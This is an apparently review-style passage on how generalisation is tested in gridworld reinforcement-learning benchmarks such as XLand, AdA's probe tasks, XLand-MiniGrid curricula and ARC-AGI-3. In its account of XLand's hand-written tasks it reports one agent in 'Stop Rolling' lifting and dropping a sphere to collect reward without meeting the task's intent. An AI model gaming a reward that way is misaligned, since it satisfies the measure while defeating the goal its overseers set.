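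The reward-trained score depended heavily on the training method. When the speaker practised sequences of all lengths from the start, it came to send nearly the same message every time, and the score on new sequences was only 2.3 per cent. The 15.8 per cent came from a speaker that practised single operations first, then pairs, then sequences of three. Adding a training term that favoured informative messages raised the score to 15.0 per cent without this ordering. A very low score on new combinations can therefore come from failed training, and a better training method may remove much of the problem.

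Capone's check would also be useful in XLand-MiniGrid. TileNearUp(a, b) and TileNearDown(b, a) reward the same arrangements, so if only the "up" version were withheld, every test task would have an equivalent in training that looked the same to the agent. Nikulin and colleagues avoided this by withholding all four directions together.

### Degrees of novelty

Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, separate four degrees of novelty within one set of puzzles. The puzzles resemble Sudoku on a 6 by 6 grid, with each of the numbers 1 to 6 appearing once in every row and column. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule requires each number in row 6 to be 3 more than the number in the same column of row 1, starting again from 1 after 6. The model fills in the blank cells and, as in COGITAO, learns from correct solutions, without reinforcement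 learning.

The same four degrees can be applied to gridworld tasks:

| What is new | In the Sudoku-like worlds | A counterpart in XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | new blanks in a familiar world | a familiar ruleset with the objects in new places |
| The combination | familiar rules in a new set | a new ruleset from the same generator |
| The pairing | two rules that never occurred together | a goal type and a rule type that never occurred together |
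| The rule | a new rule made of familiar components | a directional goal after training with directional rules |

Gangloff and Hůla trained models on 500 worlds with 2,000 puzzles each. One model received a symbolic description of the rules, another received two solved puzzles from the same world, and a third received neither and had only the cells already filled in. The third model solved 61 per cent of new puzzles in familiar worlds on the main split, so a model can solve many of these puzzles without information about the rules.

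The model with descriptions solved 99 per cent of the puzzles that combined familiar rules in new ways, and the model with examples solved 95 per cent. The figure in COGITAO was 0.1 per cent, and at least two differences between the studies could help to explain the gap.

The first is how much of each new combination was familiar. A pool of 49 rules has 1,176 possible pairs. With roughly three rules each, 500 training worlds contain about 1,500 pairs, counting repeats. Most pairs of rules in a new combination had therefore probably occurred in training. None of COGITAO's test pairs had occurred in training.

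The order of operations may also matter. A solution must satisfy all the Sudoku-like rules at once, whereas in COGITAO each transformation changes the grid that the next one acts on. Production rules in XLand-MiniGrid are more like COGITAO's transformations, because the agent has to make one object before it can use it to make another.

But when a new rule contained components that had never occurred together, the model with descriptions did worse than the model with no information about the rules, while the model with examples still did better. The unfamiliar descriptions may have misled the model. Gangloff and Hůla also varied how often related rules occurred together in training while keeping the test worlds the same. They concluded that this exposure limited performance more than the size of the model or the use of symbols did.

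This distinction also applies to the left-out goals in XLand-MiniGrid. In the three benchmarks with production rules, the agent could encounter rules that combined nearness and direction, but no goals that did. In the trivial benchmark, it could encounter neither. If agents behave like the models in this study, practice with directional rules should help them with directional goals. Repeating the experiment with the directional rules removed as well would test this.

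### Splits by combination and by depth in task spaces

Whether a combination counts as new also depends on how finely one describes it. If all chain lengths are equally common in AdA's training pool of 500,000 games, chains average 1.5 pairs of neighbouring rules, or about 750,000 pairs in total. The roughly 1,000 possible conditions for a rule form about a million pairs. If these were equally likely, nearly half would never occur in training, and many of the pairs in AdA's test games would be new.

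But those conditions use only seven relations, such as "near" and "hold", applied to different objects. Seven relations form only 49 ordered pairs, and each would occur about 15,000 times. AdA's test therefore contained many new pairs of specific conditions but almost certainly no new pairs of relations. To test new pairs of relations, DeepMind's researchers would have had to leave some of the 49 out of training.

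Researchers could also use the published XLand-MiniGrid benchmarks to test whether agents generalise to deeper tasks. Tasks in the medium benchmark have at most two levels of rules below the goal. About 88 per cent of tasks in the high benchmark have three, by the same rough estimate used earlier for the size of task trees. Researchers could train an agent on the medium benchmark and test it only on these three-level tasks.

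Even perfect play earns less on the deeper tasks, so a lower score on them would not by itself show poor generalisation. Training another agent on the high benchmark would show what score is achievable with practice. If that agent averaged 0.4 per trial on the deeper tasks and the medium-trained agent only 0.1, most of the shortfall would come from the lack of practice. The two benchmarks also differ slightly in their distractors, but users can keep these the same by running the generator with their own settings.

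## Tests on hand-written tasks and comparisons with people

A generator can supply thousands of test tasks, but it is often hard to tell what a given task requires. If an agent earns reward in a random XLand game with three options, it may have planned several moves ahead, or one option may have been easy to satisfy by accident. Stooke and colleagues therefore also wrote tasks by hand, each with an identifiable challenge, such as hiding from an opponent or building a ramp. Their generator produces some of these challenges very rarely and others never.

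A success rate on hand-written tasks can't be extended to the whole task space, because the researchers chose the tasks. Each task is more like a small experiment on a particular skill.

### XLand's 42 tasks

Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 such tasks and kept them out of training. The final agent earned some reward on 36. Its average return was 585. No task can yield more than 900, one point for each time step, so this is at least 65 per cent of what a perfect player would earn.

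Several tasks are versions of well-known games. In Capture the Flag, each player has to carry the opponent's cube back to its own base while its own cube is also there. The agent had not played this game or Hide and Seek in training. It had played games in which its goal was to see the other player, but the other player had a different goal from hiding. As the hider, the final agent often ran up a ramp to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go the long way round.

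Some of the 36 successes show little about what the agents can do. In one task, the player only has to stay where it starts. In another, Stop Rolling, the agent earns reward while a sphere on a slope is off the bottom floor and not in the agent's grip. The best fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward during the brief falls. The fifth-generation agent actually stopped the sphere by throwing it up the slope and blocking it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the trial.

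The six failures are more informative than most of the successes:

- Three tasks require the agent to lead or herd another player to a particular place.
- Two require it to use objects to climb to a higher floor or cross a wide gap.
- In the last, the agent can see a cube from the start but has to take an indirect route to it.

In the easier of the two "Make Follow" tasks, the other player is programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only has to walk to the right floor. But the agent cannot see the other player's goal, and it did not experiment to find out how that player would react. After another 100 million steps of training on this one task, which took about 30 minutes, it succeeded consistently.

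Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on a number of other hand-written tasks in the same way. Its average score rose from 39 per cent of the 900-point maximum to 77 per cent. An agent trained from scratch for the same 100 million steps averaged 9 per cent and failed completely on most tasks. The earlier training had evidently taught the agent a lot that its scores before fine-tuning did not show.

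The best-known success is a case of tool use. The agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but the world had no ramp, which never happens in generated worlds. It threw objects around until a slab landed leaning against the upper floor. It then froze the slab with a gadget that holds an object in place for five seconds, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or that it may just move things around when it does not know what to do, in which case the slab landed there by luck. They describe a single run, and a very similar climbing task is among the six failures. The agent also failed when it needed several ramps.

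In tasks with a chasm in the floor, the agent tended to walk into it and get stuck. Its training worlds had no inescapable places, so it had no chance to learn to avoid them.

### Probe tasks for AdA

DeepMind's researchers wrote 58 "probe tasks" to study AdA, 30 for one player and 28 for two. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* explains that random test tasks are often hard for people to understand, whereas the probe tasks are intuitive and call for clearly different behaviour. Most of the probe tasks involve several hidden production rules in a complicated landscape.

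In a few of the probes, it is possible to work out how well an ideal player would do. In "3 spheres jumbled", holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, and there is only time to reach one sphere per trial. On the first trial the player can do no better than guess, so its chance of success is 1/3. On the second, it repeats its choice if that was right and otherwise guesses between the other two:

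1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

By the third trial an ideal player always succeeds. A player that learned nothing would stay at 1/3.

Four probes called "Same signature" have the same landscape, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. In one, the player has to bring two objects of the same colour together. In another, it has to trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. In the fourth, it must first destroy a black sphere that would otherwise ruin the goal object. No fixed routine works for all four, so a player that does well on all of them must have learned something during the trials.

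In another pair of probes, the player sees a black cube on the left and a yellow cube on the right, then has to choose a path when both are out of sight. With few trials, AdA scored lower when the target was the yellow cube than when it was the black one. It seems to have picked up a preference in training, either for black cubes or for things on its left. The pair can't distinguish these explanations because the target's colour and side change together, but adding two versions with the cubes swapped would.

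The researchers kept the probes out of AdA's training, but they used AdA's probe scores to choose the settings for training their best agent. They may have chosen settings that happened to suit these 30 tasks, which would make the scores slightly too high. The original XLand work used a separate validation set to choose settings.

### "Wrong pair disappears", trial by trial

In this probe, the goal is to hold a black cube, but there is no black cube at the start. One hidden rule creates it. The other destroys objects that the player needs. The landscape limits the player's view and has ledges that it can drop from but not climb back up. An episode might go like this:

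1. In the first trial, the player knows its goal and knows that two rules exist, but not what they do. It brings two objects together and both vanish. They were needed for the black cube, so the player can earn nothing for the rest of the trial.
2. The second trial starts with everything back in its old place. A player that remembers the first trial avoids that pair and tries another combination. A black cube appears, and the player picks it up and earns reward for as long as it holds it.
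3. From the third trial on, the player can go straight to the right objects. In a trial of 300 steps, picking up the cube at step 200 earns about 100 points, and picking it up at step 80 earns about 220.

AdA behaved much like this. In episodes of one or two trials, it tried different combinations and came across either the solution or the dead end. With more trials, it solved the task more often and faster. In eight-trial episodes, its score on the last trial was close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the probe tasks.

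### A hundred human players

To find out whether people improve at a similar rate, the researchers had 100 people play the 30 single-player probes. They do not describe how they recruited the participants. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty to get used to the mouse and keyboard, the display and how production rules work.

A person's memory cannot be wiped between episodes as AdA's can, so each of the 100 people played each of the 30 probes in only one episode, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Technical problems ruined 3.4 per cent of the 3,000 episodes, which left about 19 people for each combination of probe and number of trials. Everyone played the probes in a different order, with similar ones kept apart. This spread the benefit of playing earlier probes evenly over the set but did not remove it, because a person on the thirtieth probe had already played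 29, while AdA started each one with an empty memory.

The people had other advantages too. They could take as long as they liked to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial. They saw the world at 800 by 600 pixels, whereas AdA saw it at 96 by 72.

The researchers first divided each score by the fine-tuned copy's best reward, as they had for the random test tasks. On this scale, the median score over the 30 probes rose with the number of trials for both AdA and the people. But the people had reported a delay between their input and the response on the screen, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore drew a second graph, dividing AdA's curve by AdA's highest score and the human curve by the highest human score.

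Suppose one group improves from 0.3 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 0.8. After the second division, both go from 0.5 to 1. The graph can still show which group gets closer to its own best within a few trials, but not which group plays better, because the division removes any real difference in skill along with the effect of lag.

The researchers plot these medians without giving numbers. They conclude that AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's on most probes, especially over the first few trials.

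AdA could score 0 on 14 of the 30 probes without changing its median. Results on single probes are also noisier for people than for AdA. The standard deviation of AdA's score on one attempt was as high as 0.43, so the researchers averaged 50 attempts, which reduced it to about 0.06. If human scores vary as much, an average over 19 people has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

### Where people and AdA came apart

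Some probes come in two versions, one with hidden rules and one with visible rules, which helps to separate discovering a rule from carrying it out. A player that fails only when the rules are hidden probably had trouble discovering them. If a player fails in both versions, something else must be at least part of the problem, perhaps planning or handling the objects.

"Small workstation" is one of these. Eight objects lie near the player on top of a tall plateau, and the player has to combine them by triggering five rules, some more than once. A clumsy touch can knock an object over the edge. AdA solved the version with visible rules and people did not. People could read the rules, so they probably failed because the objects were hard to control, as the researchers also suspect. Lag would have made this worse. The result is weak evidence that AdA reasons or learns better than a person.

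By contrast, people solved "Spacer tool" and AdA did not. The player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching them destroys them, so the solution is to push them with a third object. Even a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the probes failed. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand's random tasks, so AdA had had almost no practice at it, while people do it every day.

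The probe "Crafting tree, hidden shortcut" tests whether a player keeps experimenting once it has a solution. The player can read a complete, working recipe for the goal object, but using a hidden rule would be faster. A player that only follows the recipe will score reasonably well but never find the shortcut.

### What "human timescale" covers

The phrase refers to the time an agent needs on a new task after training. A trial lasts at most 40 seconds, so even the longest human episodes took little more than five minutes. Within that time, both AdA and the people improved on most of the probes.

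The phrase does not cover training, which took AdA 100 billion steps. At 7.5 steps per second of simulated time, that is about 420 years of play in this one world. People had 23 practice tasks, but they also knew from ordinary life that things stay where you leave them, that round objects roll and that you can use a stick to push something without touching it. The study has no way to measure how much the results of either AdA or people depended on what they already knew.

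The comparison is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that learns from a handful of attempts, which had been in doubt for a world this complicated. It is much weaker evidence that AdA learns the way a person does. The result on "Spacer tool" suggests that AdA's fast learning depends on having practised something similar, and 30 probes, several of them variants of one another, are too few to establish the limits of that ability.

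XLand-MiniGrid has no such set of probes. They would be easy to write, because a ruleset is only a few rows of numbers. "Same signature" could be adapted directly by keeping the goal and starting objects and changing the rules, but "Spacer tool" would not work because the agent cannot push anything. People could also play on a grid without needing fine control or being much affected by lag.

### ARC-AGI-3

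The largest recent comparison of people and machines in grid worlds with hidden rules uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games from outside the XLand line. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and describes the games as hand-made by a team of game designers, with no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, 2026). Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Unlike AdA, the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules.

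ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants came for 90 minutes and received a fee, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, without practice, and received the same information as the AI systems.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person did. The result is also partly due to the design, because the foundation revised or removed games that proved too hard. In total, people made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and succeeded in 145, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one of the games completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

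The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline. If the baseline is 40 actions and a model takes 50, the ratio is 0.8. The Decoder reported that at launch the score was the square of this ratio, 0.64 in this example, and the baseline was the second-best of ten people. ARC Prize later switched to the median, because one lucky run could set the standard for a level. The median includes only people who completed the level, so a model that scores 100 per cent has done better than the average participant.

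At launch, the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent. The best scores are now at or close to 100 per cent, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The September results in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other three rows are from results released on 4 December and reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

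| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve.

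These models did not train on millions of variants of the same games, so ARC-AGI-3 tests broader generalisation than AdA's probes do. However, their general training data was very large, and nobody knows how many similar puzzles it included. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, like most gridworld tasks.

The gap between the two columns shows that a low score can reflect the test settings as well as the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6, with the same weights, did about three times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 completed all six levels with these settings. A player that forgets why it made its last move has to keep rediscovering the rules,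 much as an RL² agent would if its hidden state were wiped in the middle of a trial.

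## Experiments that change the set of training tasks

The studies described so far mostly train an agent in one way and then vary the test, but researchers can also keep the test fixed and vary the training tasks. If two agents have the same network and the same amount of training, a difference between their scores on unseen tasks should come from the tasks they trained on.

### More training tasks

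DeepMind's researchers tried this with AdA's task pool. Each task in the pool combines a world (terrain and starting positions) with a game (a goal and production rules), so the number of tasks is the product of the two. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares two pools:

| | Small pool | Large pool | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 times |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 times |
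| Tasks | 200 million | 25 billion | 125 times |

The researchers trained a Transformer with 23 million parameters and one with 75 million on each pool, for 25 billion steps. Both did better on unseen tasks after training on the large pool, especially at the 20th percentile, and the larger network gained more.

This is puzzling at first, because no agent could train on every task in even the small pool. Each training task runs for 30 episodes, or roughly 20,000 steps, assuming the midpoints of the possible ranges (3.5 trials per episode and about 190 steps per trial). The whole training run therefore has room for about 1.3 million tasks, less than 1 per cent of the small pool. The agent rarely met the same combination of world and game twice, but it did meet individual games and worlds repeatedly. In the small pool, each game came up about 25 times on average and each world more than 300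 times. In the large pool, the averages were about 2.5 and 25.

If a game recurs often in training, the network can memorise it. The network could recognise the game from its goal and objects and store the solution in its weights, instead of learning to find it by experiment. This would earn reward in training but would not help with a new game. The researchers suggest that the small pool reduced the larger network's performance more because a larger network can memorise more. They could have checked this by comparing scores on training tasks with scores on unseen ones, but they report only scores on unseen tasks. The larger network may have memorised nothing and just be better at learning from varied experience.

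The experiment doesn't show whether the extra worlds or the extra games helped, because the researchers increased both together. More terrain might mainly improve navigation, while more games might make the agent better at discovering rules. Training on two more pools would separate the effects, one with 50,000 worlds and 50,000 games and the other with 4,000 worlds and 500,000 games. All four agents also spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating the same teacher, which had trained only on the small pool. This probably made their results more alike.

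Each result comes from a single training seed. The researchers considered one seed enough because the standard deviation across five seeds in a separate check was at most 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile. But they ran this check only on the smaller network, and the finding that the larger network gained more depends on four single runs, each with its own error.

### More complicated training tasks

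In another experiment, the researchers changed how complicated the tasks were while keeping their number roughly the same. One pool combined 50,000 games with 4,000 varied worlds. The other placed 50,000 games in an empty room, with 5,000 starting arrangements. They trained networks of several sizes on each pool for 23 billion steps. The networks had 6 million to 75 million parameters for the varied worlds and 6 million to 57 million for the empty room.

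On varied terrain, scores kept rising as the network grew, up to 75 million parameters, but in the empty room they began to fall beyond 42 million. The researchers conclude that simple tasks can limit the benefit of a larger network. Memorisation could again be part of the reason, since a familiar game is presumably easier to recognise in an empty room than on new terrain.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the number of tasks, because the agents had different teachers. The teacher for the empty room came from a line of more than six generations that began with agents from the original XLand, while the other teacher had learned from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the teachers and the tasks. They also tested each agent only on new tasks of the kind it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show which pool better prepares an agent for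 the same unseen tasks. Researchers could run a cleaner version in XLand-MiniGrid by training agents on the same rulesets in one room or in nine, without teachers, and then testing them all in both layouts.

### Choosing tasks from a pool

The pool can also stay the same while a curriculum decides which tasks the agent trains on. AdA's researchers tried two curricula.

No-op filtering, named after a control policy that performs no operations, rejects tasks that are too easy or too hard. Before a task enters training, AdA and the idle policy each attempt it ten times, for one trial each. In a trial of 200 steps, where a perfect score is about 200, the main conditions for accepting a task are:

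- AdA scores 80 or more in at most five of its ten attempts. Otherwise the task is too easy.
- AdA beats the idle policy's best score by at least 2 points at least once, or falls at least 2 points below its worst score at least three times. Otherwise AdA's actions make too little difference.
- AdA's best and worst scores are at least 2 points apart.

If AdA and the idle policy both score 0 in all ten attempts, the filter rejects the task. This keeps out impossible tasks and possible ones that AdA cannot yet do at all.

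Prioritised level replay keeps a store of promising tasks and trains on them repeatedly. In theory, the best tasks are those with high regret, which is the difference between the highest possible reward and the reward the agent earns. If perfect play earns 150 and the agent earns 40, the regret is 110. An impossible task has a regret of 0, because both perfect play and the agent earn nothing.

The highest possible reward is usually unknown, so AdA's version uses the errors in the network's own predictions as an estimate of regret. At each step, the error is

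|rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ|

where rₜ is the reward, vₜ is the total future reward that the network predicts at step t, and γ is the discount factor. If the network expects 10 points, receives 1 and now expects 14 more, the error is about 5. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn about the task. The curriculum alternates at random between two activities:

1. Four times out of five, it draws a new task from the pool and lets the agent play it without learning from it. If the average error is larger than the smallest one in a store of 1,000 tasks, the new task takes that one's place.
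2. Otherwise, it picks a task from the store and trains the agent on it. It favours tasks with large errors and tasks that it has not replayed for a while, whose errors may be out of date.

Only errors from the last trial of an episode count, because an agent that is sensibly trying things out will make many wrong predictions in early trials. If it still makes them after several trials, it probably hasn't mastered the task.

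Both curricula clearly beat uniform sampling, in which every task in the pool is equally likely to be chosen. They improved the agent's first attempt as well as later ones. Prioritised level replay did best, particularly when the agent had many trials. The uniformly trained agent did worst even though its training tasks came from the same unfiltered distribution as the test tasks. The curricula stayed ahead when the researchers counted the computation spent on trying out tasks.

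Under both curricula, training began with simpler tasks and moved on to tasks with more rules, although neither method measures the number of rules. Like the pool experiments, these comparisons used one seed per condition.

### Regret and learnability

High regret does not guarantee that an agent can learn from a task. An agent that never succeeds has the highest possible regret but gets no reward to learn from. *No Regrets* therefore scores tasks by learnability,

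p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the task. The first factor is the chance that an attempt brings a reward, and the second is how much room remains for improvement. If every task is solvable and success is worth 1 point, regret is 1 − p, and the two scores compare as follows:

| Success rate p | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
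| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also found that common estimates of regret pick out the wrong tasks. In JaxNav, a simulation of robot navigation, they examined the tasks that prioritised level replay had stored using two such estimates. The agent already succeeded in about 85 per cent of its attempts at these tasks, and their average learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02. If the success rate had been 85 per cent on every task, learnability would have been about 0.13, so most of them must have been tasks that the agent nearly always or almost never solved. The tasks with the highest learnability had an average of 0.22 and a success rate of 59 per cent.

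The researchers suspect that the estimates fail because the agent sees too little of its surroundings to predict its reward well. Their finding may not apply to AdA's curriculum, which used a different estimate in a different world. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites the result as a reason for using learnability to choose its training levels.

To test learnability on XLand-MiniGrid's high benchmark, the researchers used a method called Sampling for Learnability (SFL):

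1. Draw 40,000 random rulesets and let the current agent play each for 5,070 steps, enough for ten full-length trials.
2. Calculate the success rate on each ruleset and keep the 8,192 with the highest learnability.
3. Train only on these, and draw a new set after every four rounds of training.

With five seeds and equal computing time, SFL earned more on the evaluation rulesets than random sampling or prioritised level replay.

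SFL did so with less varied training tasks. According to the listed settings, a full run has 298 rounds with 8,192 rulesets each. Random sampling would draw about 2.4 million times from the three million rulesets and train on roughly 1.7 million different ones. SFL keeps each set for four rounds, so it would train on at most about 610,000 different rulesets. The rulesets it chose also had fewer rules than average throughout training.

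AdA's better results with a larger pool do not necessarily contradict this, because both pools in its comparison went through the same filter. The agent learns nothing from many of the random tasks in XLand-MiniGrid's high benchmark because it never solves them, and adding more of these would not help. Both results are compatible with the idea that what matters is how many different tasks the agent can learn from.

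### Difficulty or variety

With SFL, the training tasks are simpler, there are fewer of them and the agent solves more of them. Any of these changes could have improved the agent's performance on unseen tasks.

The researchers also tested other scores. One gave the same chance of selection to every ruleset that the agent solved sometimes but not always. On XLand-MiniGrid, this beat both prioritised level replay and random sampling, though by less than learnability did, so part of the benefit comes from leaving out tasks that the agent always or never solves. A score that favoured tasks with high success rates came closest to learnability, while one that favoured rarely solved tasks did poorly, so it was apparently better for this agent to err towards easy tasks.

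None of these versions separates the effect of choosing tasks adaptively from the effect of training on simpler ones. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark for four-legged robots, compares curricula with two controls: random training on easy terrain and random training on mixed terrain. An equivalent control in XLand-MiniGrid would draw random rulesets with the same numbers of rules as those SFL selects at each stage. If training on these rulesets worked as well as SFL, the curriculum's benefit would come from simpler tasks, and measuring the agent's success rate would be unnecessary.

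### Worst cases and a learned curriculum

An agent that practises simple tasks might raise its average at the expense of difficult tasks. *No Regrets* therefore also reports the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average success rate on the α per cent of tasks that the agent finds hardest. The procedure is:

1. Sample 10,000 random tasks that have a solution.
2. Let the agent attempt each task ten times, and pick out the α per cent with the lowest success rates.
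3. Let the agent attempt these tasks another ten times, and average its success rate over the new attempts only.

The repeat removes the effect of bad luck. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would still fail all ten attempts on about 10 of the 10,000 tasks, and without the repeat those tasks would wrongly look impossible for it.

At α = 5, CVaR is the average over an agent's 500 worst tasks, and at α = 100 it is the ordinary average over all tasks. It includes every failure in the chosen group, whereas the 20th percentile is a single point in the distribution. But if an agent never solves half of the tasks, its CVaR is 0 for every α up to 50. Each agent has its own set of worst tasks, so two agents with the same CVaR may fail at different tasks.

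SFL did better than random sampling and prioritised level replay on this measure too, so its better average did not come with worse results on the hardest tasks.

A year later, *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) improved on SFL. Unsupervised environment design methods adapt training tasks to the agent without knowing the test tasks. The paper's algorithm, NCC, stores 4,000 rulesets and gives each a probability of selection. During training, it shifts probability towards the highest-scoring rulesets and regularly replaces low-scoring ones with better new ones.

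NCC can score tasks by learnability or by an estimate of regret. Averaged over ten seeds, agents trained with NCC using learnability solved considerably more of the XLand-MiniGrid evaluation tasks than agents trained with SFL, prioritised level replay or random sampling, but NCC had no such advantage when it used the regret estimate. Only the score differed between the two versions of NCC, so comparing them gives better evidence for learnability than comparing two entirely different methods would. The CVaR results roughly matched the ordinary ones.

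Computing times differed considerably:

| Method | Average time per XLand-MiniGrid run |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2 h 42 min |
| Prioritised level replay | 2 h 48 min |
| NCC with the regret estimate | 2 h 53 min |
| NCC with learnability | 3 h 32 min |
| SFL | 9 h 17 min |

NCC with learnability thus outperformed SFL while taking well under half as long, though it took about a quarter longer than prioritised level replay. Monette and colleagues also prove that a simplified form of their algorithm converges to a policy that small adjustments cannot improve. The proof requires the curriculum to gain exactly what the agent loses. This holds for regret but not for learnability, so the proof does not cover the version that did best on XLand-MiniGrid.

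### Goals that agents set themselves

All these curricula choose from tasks that already have goals. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Octavio Pappalardo removes the benchmark's goals from training altogether. His method, ULEE, keeps the grids, objects and production rules, but the agent practises on goals that the training system invents:

1. A goal-search policy explores a new environment for two trials. Every fifteenth state it reaches becomes a possible goal, which makes about 34.
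2. A second network predicts how often the agent would fail at each goal after time to adapt. The system picks a random goal with a predicted failure rate between 10 and 90 per cent.
3. The agent gets an episode of at least 20 trials to find and repeat this goal. It does not know what the goal is and receives a reward only when it succeeds.
4. The agent's failure rate in the last five trials becomes training data for the prediction network. The goal-search policy earns reward for reaching states that this network considers difficult.

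By default, ULEE defines a goal only by how many objects of each kind are on the grid, because copying a state exactly would be a strange goal. In the pyramid task, one possible goal is a grid with one red, one green and one yellow ball, and no pyramid or square. The agent can reach it by bringing the blue pyramid and the purple square together. Where it leaves the red ball doesn't matter, so this goal doesn't teach it to put the red ball next to the green one, which the benchmark's own goal requires.

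Pappalardo trained the agent for 5 billion steps, plus another 25 per cent for the goal-search policy, using four seeds. He then tested it on held-out rulesets with their normal goals. Within 20 trials, it reached more than twice as many goals as a random policy or DIAYN, the earlier method based on distinct behaviours. A goal counted as reached if the agent succeeded in any one trial, so this result measures exploration.

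The agent had 30 trials on each task to adapt without any change to its weights. Its average return rose to as much as three times its initial value. But in two of the three benchmarks, it earned nothing on 60 per cent of the tasks, even in the last ten trials. Practice with self-set goals had taught it to use its experience, but not well enough for most of the harder tasks.

Several comparisons changed only how ULEE chose its goals. When a random policy replaced the goal-search policy, the agent adapted a little in the first few trials and then stopped improving. Predicting failure after adaptation worked better than predicting failure on the first attempt, and the advantage grew with the benchmark's difficulty. These results are good evidence that the choice of goals matters, since the agents otherwise trained in much the same way.

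Two fine-tuning tests measured how well ULEE prepares an agent for further training. In one, agents trained directly on 2,048 held-out tasks for up to 1 billion steps. ULEE's agent did better than agents that started from scratch or from DIAYN. But on the two harder benchmarks, no method solved 80 per cent of the tasks, and the methods without ULEE left at least 40 per cent unsolved. The agents had trained on these tasks, so the tasks' difficulty must also explain part of the low scores on new tasks.

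In the other test, agents trained on the benchmark's ordinary training tasks for up to 5 billion steps. The agent that started from ULEE again did better on held-out tasks than an RL² agent that started from scratch, but it had already practised for more than 6 billion steps, counting the goal search. The result shows that practice without the benchmark's rewards helps, but not that it helps more than the same number of extra steps on the benchmark's own goals would.

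Pappalardo also tested the agent on 14 classic MiniGrid tasks, rebuilt in the XLand-MiniGrid library. Their goals and layouts differ from those of the four-room grids the agent trained in. The table gives the average return over the last 10 of 30 trials for five of the tasks, with standard deviations across seeds. "Counts" is the default kind of goal, and "exact grid" is a version in which the agent must recreate the position of every object and stand in the right cell.

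| Task | Random policy | DIAYN, exact grid | ULEE, counts | ULEE, exact grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Find a key and reach a goal, 16 by 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 ± 0.12 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Cross an empty room, 16 by 16 | 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.42 | 0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.36 |
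| Locked room | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.00 |

The kind of goal used in training seems to have affected which skills transferred. Opening a door changes the count of open and closed doors, and picking up an object removes it from the grid, so an agent trained on counts is rewarded for both. An agent trained on exact grids has to reach particular cells, which is more useful for crossing an empty room. The differences in the empty room are uncertain because results varied so much between seeds, but only the agent trained on counts did well at unlocking doors.

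## Experiments that change what the agent is told or shown

An agent can fail on a new ruleset because it never discovers the goal, or because it knows what to do but can't find the objects, remember where they are or plan the steps. Changing the training tasks affects all of these at once, so it can't show which one caused the failure. Researchers can narrow down the cause by keeping the tasks the same and changing what the agent is told or shown.

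### Giving the agent the goal and the rules

The simplest change is to show the agent the ruleset. Nikulin and colleagues did this in their side experiment on the medium benchmark. In that experiment, the agent solved simple new rulesets, but its 20th percentile score was near zero. The network turned the goal and each rule into a list of numbers, joined these lists and combined them with its processed view of the grid.

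The pyramid task shows how much searching this information should save. Its four starting objects form six pairs. One pair makes the red ball, one ruins the trial and four do nothing. An agent that doesn't know the rules has to find out which is which, then discover that the red ball belongs next to the green one. An agent that can read the ruleset only has to find the objects and carry them to the right places.

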